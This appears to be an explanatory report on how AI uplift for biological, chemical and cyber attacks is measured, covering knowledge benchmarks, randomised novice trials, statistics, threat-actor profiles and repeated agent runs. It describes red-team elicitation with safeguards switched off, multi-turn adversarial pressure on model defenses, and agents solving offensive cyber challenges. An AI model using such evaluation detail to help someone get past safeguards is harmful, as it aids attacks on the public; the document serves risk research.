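Even on written tests, people using a model can score well below what the model scores alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models helped novices considerably, but that models working alone often did better than novices using them. The assisted novices scored 28 percent on the VCT, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to them, scored 43.8 percent by itself in SecureBio's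 tests.

A model that beats experts on prepared questions may still give a beginner wrong advice in the laboratory. In the trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI, models often gave wrong advice, according to a later analysis of the conversations reported by Homeland Security News Wire. By then, leading models had already outscored the experts on the VCT.

Knowing a field is also different from inventing something new in it. OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to use minimal, open-ended prompts to draw ideas for new biological threats out of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. According to Turner, they reported that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. Two experts using minimal prompts cannot settle whether the model can invent such threats, but their finding differs sharply from what its knowledge scores alone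 might suggest.

### Epoch AI's critique and the case for keeping the tests

Ho and Berg's main complaint is that a good result on these tests is "highly ambiguous", although a poor result is a good sign that a model adds little risk. They also found that companies published too little about most of their other biological evaluations for outsiders to interpret them. For instance, Anthropic's stated threshold in one trial was five times a baseline of 25 percent, which would be 125 percent, and the company did not explain the scale.

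Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons raise two objections that question-and-answer tests hardly address. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skills learned only by practice. The second is that an attacker needs equipment and premises, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg take both seriously but think the first may be overstated, since virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles. Donoughe goes further and argues that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. The second objection is harder to answer with better questions, although some people already have access to a laboratory.

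The two authors still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic had not shown that the model could help an amateur build a weapon, but it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, which is a sufficient reason for precaution if the possible harm is large enough. However, a test can support this argument only once. Leading models now score far above the experts on the VCT, so another five points can neither restore the earlier reassurance nor show how many more people have become able to build a weapon.

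The tests remain useful for other purposes. Computers can grade them, so evaluators can repeat them for every new model with little effort. Ho and Berg considered them the only evaluations that anyone could easily compare over time and between companies. The tests can also show when a smaller or openly available model reaches a level that only the leading models had reached before.

Such comparisons need identical conditions, which company reports often lack. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares these reports with a list of recommended disclosures and finds that developers report even the same test differently. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any one evaluation. SecureBio addresses the problem with a public dashboard of scores from one standard procedure, covering nine companies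 and more than three years.

### Adding refusals and harmful output

A knowledge score also does not show whether a model will share what it knows. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measure this separately. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and gave each a profile with three parts:

- Knowledge is the model's performance on four-option questions, with a statistical adjustment for how difficult each question is.
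- Defense is how well the model and its filters hold up when another AI system pressures it over several turns.
- Harm is how usable the dangerous content is when the model does comply, reported together with how often it does not.

The pairing in the third part adds information that a refusal-corrected score leaves out. Suppose one model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests and its answers rate 80 out of 100 for usability, while another complies with 50 percent and its answers rate 40. The first model's answers are more usable when it complies, but the second gives more harmful help overall, averaging 20 points per request compared with 4.

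Jin and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in their defense against harmful requests, and that when models with strong defenses gave in, their answers were no less usable than those of other models. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, while the usability of harmful answers did not fall. The results are more reliable as rankings than as absolute scores, because the AI judge scored defense about 24 points higher and harm about 18 points higher than three human experts did.

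FUSE does not measure skill uplift, since no novices took part. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker without laboratory resources and exclude physical execution, long-running autonomous agents, attacks through compromised tools, and actual harm after release. Their framework separates a model's knowledge from how readily it shares it, but does not test whether a person could use the answers.

### Efficiency, scale, reliability and evasion

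Knowledge scores provide almost no evidence about the other four contribution roles. To measure efficiency, evaluators would need to know how long an expert takes with and without the model. SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether a model that did well on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using AI models at work, so there were no working times to compare. Scale depends on how many targets an attacker could reach, which knowledge tests don't measure.

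A knowledge test measures accuracy, which is easy to confuse with reliability. A score of 61 percent does not mean that 61 percent of experiments would succeed with the model's advice. SecureBio averages at least ten runs of each test, which makes the score precise, but the average does not show whether the model gets the same questions right every time. Even if the model's answers were perfectly consistent, the score would not give the success rate of a long procedure in which one mistake can ruin the result.

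A model's ability to evade detection needs to be tested against an actual detector, because scores on knowledge tests and evasion tests can move in opposite directions. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) rose by about three points, while the score on SecureBio's test of evading DNA synthesis screening fell by three.

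## Controlled trials with human participants

A controlled trial measures task performance, the more direct endpoint for skill uplift. Researchers recruit people who lack the relevant skill and randomly assign each to use either AI or the comparator, usually the ordinary internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders judge the work without knowing which group it came from.

Random assignment spreads motivation, talent and prior knowledge roughly evenly between the groups. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might choose the model, and the effect of their motivation would look like an effect of AI. Blinded grading prevents a grader who expects AI to help from marking that group's work generously. But participants will always know whether they have a model, and this may change how hard they try.

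*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. Comparing the model's results with the assisted group's shows whether people add anything to the model's answer or merely pass it on.

### Risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

Suppose 20 of 100 people complete a task with only the internet, and 54 of 100 complete it with a model. Statisticians commonly express this gain in three ways. They use the word "risk", borrowed from medicine, even when the outcome is a success.

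- The risk difference is one success rate minus the other: 54 − 20 = 34 percentage points.
- The risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other: 54 ÷ 20 = 2.7.
- The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds are 54 ÷ 46 = 1.17 with the model and 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 without it, so the odds ratio is 4.7.

People with the model therefore have 4.7 times the odds of success but are 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. The table shows what an odds ratio of 4.7 means at different baseline success rates.

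| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4.5 percent | 4.5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 percent | 34.3 percent | 3.4 | 24.3 points |
| 20 percent | 54.0 percent | 2.7 | 34.0 points |
| 50 percent | 82.5 percent | 1.6 | 32.5 points |

AISI also found an odds ratio of 4.7 for non-experts writing feasible virus-recovery protocols, the result that CSIS cites. The ratio alone does not show how many more people succeeded. It could mean three or four extra successes per hundred people, or more than thirty, depending on the internet group's success rate.

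Odds ratios are common because they come directly from logistic regression, the standard method for analysing successes and failures while adjusting for differences between people or questions. They are also easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues, a team led by Scale AI and SecureBio, write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but they label the 95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an interval for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5 percent to 18 percent, so 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio.

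### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect. It took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

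The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. For safety, the researchers used a virus that does not cause disease and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried one project from beginning to end. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their misuse filters switched off. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups' samples together before the assessors saw them.

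A primary endpoint is the outcome that researchers name in advance as the main test of their question. Here it was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The risk difference was −1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), and the risk ratio was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). The odds ratio was almost the same, at 0.78, because success was rare.

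A confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Here, that range runs from the model cutting the success rate by three quarters to the model raising it more than two and a half times. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the model had no effect.

The interval is wide because the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90 percent power, assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would succeed. Experts and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, expected 12 and 27 percent. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73 percent power to detect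 a tripling.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should aim for at least 95 percent power, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They also want researchers who find no significant effect to run an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance how large an effect would matter and claiming safety only if the data rule out anything that large. Their example of the smallest effect that would matter is a fivefold improvement. The laboratory result would meet that standard, since the upper end of its interval is 2.62, but it would fail if the limit were a doubling. So the trial gives some reassurance about mid-2025 models, but only against large effects.

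### Secondary endpoints and the choice among them

Only nine of 153 people fully succeeded, so the primary endpoint gives very little information about where a model helps. Researchers can learn more from secondary endpoints, which are outcomes they name in advance but do not treat as the main test. Hong and colleagues used success in the individual tasks.

| Outcome | Risk difference | Risk ratio (95 percent interval) |
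|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | −1.4 points | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, the value that would mean no effect. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group.

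The researchers then pooled all five tasks, including a preliminary test of measuring liquids, in a statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent. They designed this post-hoc analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one. The 1.42 estimate is for a single task, and for the whole core sequence the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

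Researchers can also learn from participants who never finish by recording how far they get. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group had got that far. The steps are not separate tests, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead shows up again at each later step. An early lead also does not always help. In the DNA task, the model group requested materials sooner but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the internet group. Stepwise progress is a surrogate for completion, so using it requires evidence that people who get further eventually finish.

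Time to completion is closer to a measure of efficiency. Over a window of about 53 days, the model group spent an average of 33.3 days without succeeding at growing cells, and the internet group spent 39.3, a difference of six days (95 percent interval, one to 11 days). Part of the difference comes from more people in the model group succeeding at all, because someone who never succeeds counts as unfinished for the whole window. Participants also worked on several tasks in parallel, so a late finish in one might only mean they had concentrated on another. The other core tasks showed no significant difference in time.

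The more endpoints a trial has, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to show an effect by chance. If AI had no effect and researchers ran 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, they would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive. Anyone who picks an endpoint after seeing the results can therefore present a chance result as an effect of AI, perhaps without intending to.

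A writer could quote the laboratory trial selectively to argue either for or against uplift. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of the model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group (P = 0.025). This difference does not prove uplift. Excluding the people who left early undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, since the model may have influenced who stayed. The result also comes from one of four secondary tasks, and a standard correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125. A writer arguing against uplift could quote only the DNA task, where the model group did slightly worse.

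Registering the endpoints beforehand is the main protection, though plans sometimes have to change. Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little material to reach that figure. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one suited to rare events. They made both changes before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour a result.

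### Trials of written answers and plans

Trials that stay on a computer or on paper are cheaper and can test a wider range of tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The main outcome was accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without. On the test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3 and 10.4 percent. Both groups scored zero on a coding task about evasion, so the large gain in knowledge did not carry over to that ability.

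The design was weaker than the size of these effects suggests. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the coding and long-form tasks. The other ten took the question-and-answer tests, alternating between working with and without models. Alternating controls for individual talent because each person is compared with themselves, but the virology scores still come from only ten people. The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, but they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

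Models made no significant difference in one set of tasks, which required the novices to design a long virology procedure. The novices scored 53.4 percent with models and 58.2 percent without. The researchers had given both groups the published paper that describes the method, and they suspect that this removed most of what a model could add. A novice who already has the right document gains less from AI than one who must find it, so the result depends heavily on what participants are given. The instructions also lacked a required part, which makes the result harder to interpret.

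*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which tested whole plans. The researchers, from Amazon and a firm called Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. A panel of 67 experts graded the plans on accuracy, completeness and estimated chance of success, without knowing which writers had used a model.

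One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to declare "material uplift" only if some metric improved by at least 10 percent of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and both conditions held for new plans and for revised ones.

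Only radiological plans met the rule. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift, and in chemistry the model helped only with the operational side of revised plans. In at least one field, the results for new and revised plans were significant in opposite directions. The developers then changed the model's training and filters, and it no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

The rule partly protects against a flaw in the design. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so an improvement on the second day might come from the extra day's work. Under the rule, new plans must also improve, so the extra day alone cannot produce a finding of uplift. But a rule this strict can miss real effects, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues warn against severe corrections for multiple tests. The results also call for caution because Gupta and colleagues do not mention random assignment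 when they describe balancing the groups by prior experience with language models, and they report their main results without confidence intervals.

Their results also show that a model's apparent expertise is a poor measure of uplift. The experts judged the instruction to be at expert level in 69 percent of the model-assisted chemical plans and 68 percent of the radiological plans, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. This may be because participants in the chemical group could find enough information online without the model.

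Earlier trials of this kind were small. Gupta and colleagues summarise a study by the research organisation RAND that assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a 2023 language model. The study found no significant difference in the plans' viability (P = 0.64), but with 15 teams it could have detected only a very large effect.

### Why written work and laboratory work gave different answers

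The age of the models cannot explain the contrast between Zhang and colleagues' novices and the laboratory participants, because both groups had access to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models' age does affect how far either result applies now, since leading models have become much better at virology questions. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release model that they do not name.

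The endpoints explain more, because a written answer succeeds if it matches an answer key and a plan succeeds if graders find it convincing, while in the laboratory the cells had to survive and the DNA had to have exactly the right sequence. The models' wrong advice included incorrect sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Some of the difficulty was also physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show how to do the steps by hand.

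Success without AI was rare in both trials, at about 5 percent of answers on the written tests and 6.6 percent of people in the laboratory. But the trials also differed in how much data each person provided. Each of the ten people who took the written tests answered many questions, while each laboratory participant produced a single result on the primary endpoint. Repeated answers from one person are partly redundant, but they still help to detect a large effect. The laboratory trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so its result is compatible with some uplift from AI. It is harder to reconcile with a gain as large as the one on the written tests.

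Skill with the models may also matter. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using them, but 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More experienced users might have done better. But the people who used the models most were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which counts against the idea that the rest only needed to use them more.

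Researchers could directly test whether a written protocol is a good surrogate for lab performance by having novices write protocols for a harmless procedure, grading them, and then having the same people carry them out. If the grades predicted success in the lab, trials that only grade written protocols would deserve more trust. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more general check, in which researchers show that a safe proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks before relying on it, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That threshold is low for a decision about mass-casualty weapons, since it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

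### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials take months, and developers release new models faster than that. The framework that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, called harmful capability uplift, tries to get around this by predicting the result of a trial from cheaper tests. It starts with a ratio:

**U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it**

A U of 1 means no uplift, and a U of 5 means performance is five times as high with AI. For success rates, U is the risk ratio. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have.

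In a small trial, that warning could easily be false. If none of 20 people succeeds without AI and one of 20 succeeds with it, U is infinite, but the true success rate without AI could still be more than 10 percent. A ratio also does not show the absolute change. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 15 to 75 percent both give U = 5, although the second adds 15 times as many successes.

To predict U for a new model, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression to past trials:

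**U ≈ β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …**

Each weight β is the change in U when that benchmark score rises by one point. Once researchers have estimated the weights, they can forecast U for a new model from its benchmark scores, without recruiting participants. They would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the forecast passes a limit set in advance.

The equation's main weakness is the shortage of trials to fit it to. An equation with five benchmarks needs more than five trials to estimate its weights, and many more to estimate them well. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together as models improve, which makes it hard to tell which score matters. The equation cannot use cases where U is infinite, although those cases worry its designers most.

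A single equation also would not work for every endpoint. For models of the same generation, U was about 5.4 on the virology questions (27.7 percent divided by 5.1 percent) and 0.79 for the core laboratory sequence. No single set of weights can produce both numbers from the same benchmark scores, so each endpoint would need its own series of trials. The forecasts matter most for new models with scores higher than any in the past data, but a straight-line relationship is least certain in that range. If a forecast is too low, it will not trigger the trial that could correct it. The spot checks would have to catch such errors, so evaluators should choose which models to check without looking at the forecasts.

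## Measuring how many more people become capable

Trials usually report a group's average improvement, but the risk equation uses the number of people who can do what a harm requires. Suppose a task requires a score of 80, and a model raises a group's average from 40 to 50. If everyone gained ten points and the best person started at 65, nobody can do the task. If instead a fifth of the group went from 35 to 85 and the others gained nothing, the average rose by the same ten points, but that fifth can now do the task.

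Real results have the same ambiguity. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 7 percent chance of releasing the agent as intended. Every plan might have had a 7 percent chance, or one plan in ten might have had a 70 percent chance and the rest none. Some novices would have come close to a workable plan only in the second case.

### Endpoints that describe a distribution

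Three endpoints preserve the information that an average loses:

- The threshold-crossing share is the share of participants who score above a fixed level, which researchers should set in advance at the skill the harm requires. The success rate in the laboratory trial is a share of this kind, with the pass mark as the threshold.
- A quantile effect is the gain at a chosen point in the ranking. For example, researchers can take the score that only the top tenth of the AI group exceeds and subtract the score that only the top tenth of the internet group exceeds. This helps when nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. But it compares two groups, not the same people before and after, and AI may change who is in the top tenth.
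- The estimated number of capable actors is the threshold-crossing share multiplied by the size of a population. A trial can supply the share, but the population has to come from other evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose skill in a population follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation is the usual unit of spread. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in 740 is more than three above it. Suppose a model then raises everyone's skill by half a standard deviation.

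| Skill the harm requires | Capable without AI | Capable with AI | Ratio | Extra people per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above average | 15.9 percent | 30.9 percent | 1.9 | about 150,000 |
| 2 above average | 2.3 percent | 6.7 percent | 2.9 | about 44,000 |
| 3 above average | 0.135 percent | 0.62 percent | 4.6 | about 4,900 |

The average gain is the same in every row, but the number of capable people rises 4.6-fold for the hardest task and less than twofold for the easiest. This is because the bell curve thins out quickly, so few people start above a high threshold and many more are just below it. Far more people still become capable of the easiest task than of the hardest.

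The ratio also depends on the shape of the curve far from the average, where there is little data. The logistic distribution is another bell-shaped curve, with slightly more people at the extremes. With the same gain and the same threshold of 3, it gives a ratio of about 2.5 instead of 4.6.

### Why ordinary trials miss rare successes

If 0.62 percent of people can do a task with AI, researchers need about 480 participants for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. With 77 participants, the size of the AI group in the laboratory trial, the chance is 38 percent.

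Showing that AI caused the rise from 0.135 to 0.62 percent takes many more people. A trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to take part and more than 2,000 registered, but each of the four weapon domains ended up with between 35 and 49 people per group.

Researchers could instead recruit people just below the threshold. In the example, everyone who becomes capable of the hardest task was already at least 2.5 standard deviations above average. Fewer than one person in 200 falls between that level and the threshold, so a general call for volunteers would find few of them, but a graduate department might have many. A fairly small trial could measure what share of them cross the threshold, and researchers could then multiply that share by an estimate of how many such people there are.

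### When gains are unequal

Models may help less skilled people more than skilled people, which researchers call skill levelling, or they may do the reverse. The next table keeps the average gain at half a standard deviation but varies who gains more. Under levelling, someone two standard deviations below average gains 0.7 standard deviations, and someone two above gains 0.3. When skilled people gain more, the two figures swap.

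| Who gains more | Above a threshold of 1 | Above a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker people | 28.9 percent | 0.27 percent |
| Everyone equally | 30.9 percent | 0.62 percent |
| Stronger people | 32.5 percent | 1.15 percent |

The pattern hardly changes the number of capable people at the low threshold, but changes it fourfold at the high one. A finding that novices gain most may therefore be less alarming than it sounds if the harm is very difficult to cause, because most novices remain far below the required level. The same finding would matter a great deal for an easy crime such as basic fraud.

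This creates a difficulty for trials that exclude skilled people. Gupta and colleagues set both a floor and a ceiling on expertise. In every domain except nuclear, they excluded people with no relevant training because such people could not act on a model's instructions. They also excluded people above the ceiling because experts can already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured uplift.

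The argument for the floor is reasonable, but the one for the ceiling is weaker. Experts in the group without the model would also do well, so the comparison already accounts for what experts can do unaided. The ceiling also excludes people who are skilled but not yet capable, who are the most likely to cross a high threshold with a little help. It does suit developers' safety policies, which mostly address whether a model helps non-experts.

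### Using threat-actor profiles to decide whom to recruit

Developers are often vague about which actor they are worried about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares the safety policies of 12 developers. One of the most specific, from the company Magic, describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies use terms such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and at least three describe no actor.

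One proposal is to describe every actor by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. Evaluators would choose an actor profile before designing a test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it would set in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | How hard participants may push or modify the model |
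| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Participants' training, and the subtasks to give them ready-made |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Team size and division of labour |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Equipment and software |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Budget |
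| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Length, including time to get used to the setting |

One of his two worked profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone in a shared university laboratory and has several months but little money. For this profile, he suggests recruiting people with doctorates or postdoctoral experience, because the researcher already has the relevant knowledge, and testing whether the model helps them plan. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds, some skill with AI and limited knowledge of their targets. For them, he would test over several sessions whether the model speeds up research on targets and lowers the expertise an attack requires. Labelling both profiles "moderately capable" would hide these differences.

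In terms of the taxonomy, the laboratory trial's result is specific to novices who work alone but have eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Few real attackers would fit that description, though a new student or technician might.

The tiers need testing before evaluators rely on them. James Zhang says the graduate researcher has used little beyond consumer AI tools, but he places the researcher in a tier he defines as running one's own models. If Zhang can misplace his own example, two companies could easily assign different tiers to the same actor. The tiers also allow 12,500 combinations, and Zhang does not estimate how many people fit each one, although the number of capable actors depends on this. His evidence on money offers a partial guide, since nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe cost less than about $50,000.

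### Whether novices or experts gain more

The most direct evidence in cybersecurity comes from a randomised trial with 157 people, which AISI commissioned from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports results separately for novices and participants with technical skills. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it.

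These figures suggest skill levelling, but the evidence is weak. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. The speed comparison also leaves out everyone who failed. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about who would cross a higher threshold. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, which may have reduced the measured gains.

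Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain, a gain that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some basic skills, some motivation to continue, or both. If so, AI may increase the number of people who begin an attack more than the number who can finish a difficult one.

A few months later, part of the same team gave the challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, so the threshold for these challenges had fallen to being able to install and run the agent. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 3 to the population average would increase the number of capable people 370-fold, far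 more than any plausible improvement in people's own skill would. But the targets had no active defenders, so the threshold may not have fallen as far for attacks on well-protected organisations.

A commercial contest seems to have produced the opposite result. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over three days. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became considerably more productive, while less skilled teams did worse. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that teams in the middle of the skill range benefited most, and that some weaker teams with AI were 12.5 percent slower because they could not check the results or direct the agents well. The contest did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the RAND trial is better evidence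 of AI's effect, but trouble checking results and directing agents is a plausible reason why beginners might gain less.

In biology, Hong and colleagues looked for subgroups that gained more from AI, but only in the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the others. They found no significant difference in AI's effect by prior biology experience (P = 0.27), prior experience with language models (P = 0.12) or nonverbal reasoning (P = 0.90). These tests could easily have missed a real difference, because comparing the effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as measuring the overall effect with the same precision. All the participants were novices, so the trial cannot show what an expert would gain.

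Nonverbal reasoning had nearly the same association with success in both groups. The odds ratios were 1.95 in the internet group and 1.84 in the AI group, and the direct test found no sign of a difference between them. The association was statistically significant only in the internet group, but that isn't evidence that AI made reasoning ability less important.

The trial by Zhang and colleagues cannot settle the question either, because its technical and non-technical participants did different tasks, which could explain any difference in how much the two groups gained.

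Hong and colleagues expect experts to use models better because they ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers, but this advantage may be shrinking. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the trial's conversations and found that a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method where a 2026 model recommended the right ones. More accurate advice should help novices most, since they are the least able to spot mistakes, but only a new trial can show whether more of them would succeed.

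### Student volunteers and real attackers

Participants in these trials may not behave like attackers. In the laboratory trial, 81 percent were undergraduates, recruited through advertisements around Boston and paid by the hour with a completion bonus. They could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker might work longer, recruit a friend who has a skill they lack, and persist after failures that would make a participant give up.

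Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the people in the trial, but attackers might not gain the same amount. A motivated attacker might gain more than a volunteer by persisting until the model's advice worked. But they might also gain less, because they would not need the part of onboarding uplift that comes from encouragement and might eventually find the same information without AI.

Gupta and colleagues gave participants a fixed budget and a page on their fictional attacker's life, radicalisation and motives. This probably makes the plans more realistic, but a role-play cannot reproduce months of commitment. James Zhang's taxonomy has no attribute for motive, so matching participants to a profile would solve only part of the problem. It would be better to measure volunteers' gains separately at each skill level and weight them by the estimated skills of real attackers. Researchers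 could also vary the bonus for success to see whether motivation changes the gain.

### Capability without intent

Counting how many more people become capable of causing a harm exaggerates the danger if the count covers the whole population, because most of those people have no wish to cause it. In the worked example, most of the 4,900 extra people per million who become capable would not become attackers.

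The relevant population is the people who would make an attempt if they could. Suppose 200 people want to cause the harm and their skills follow the same bell curve. At a threshold of 3, the expected number who can do it rises from 0.27 to 1.24, and the chance that at least one of them can rises from 24 to 71 percent. Capability therefore matters even when few people intend harm. The calculation assumes that people who want to cause harm are as skilled as everyone else, which may not be true.

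Records of past plots show that intent often exists without enough capability. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. Only 23 led to use, and none caused 100 or more casualties. Of 387 such chemical plots, 214 led to use and 11 caused at least 100 casualties. Lack of skill does not explain every failure, since police stop some plots and some plotters change their minds. The records also count plots, not people, and omit anyone who never tried because the task looked impossible. If AI makes it look possible, some of those people may try, which would also increase the number with intent.

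## Repeated runs of autonomous agents and the measurement of reliability

The risk equation also requires the probability that an attempt succeeds. Human trials measure this slowly because each participant usually makes only one attempt. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, can attempt the same task many times from an identical starting point.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the research non-profit runs AI agents repeatedly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Staff first choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in total. Each run has limits on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that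 models read and write). Afterwards, staff check whether any run broke the rules and whether the token budget was large enough. The success rate on a task is the number of successful runs divided by the number of runs that count.

### At least one success, or success every time

One success rate can look reassuring or alarming depending on how many tries an attacker gets. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries. Its strict counterpart, sometimes written pass^k, is the chance that all k tries succeed. If each try independently succeeds with probability p:

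**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

**all k succeed = p^k**

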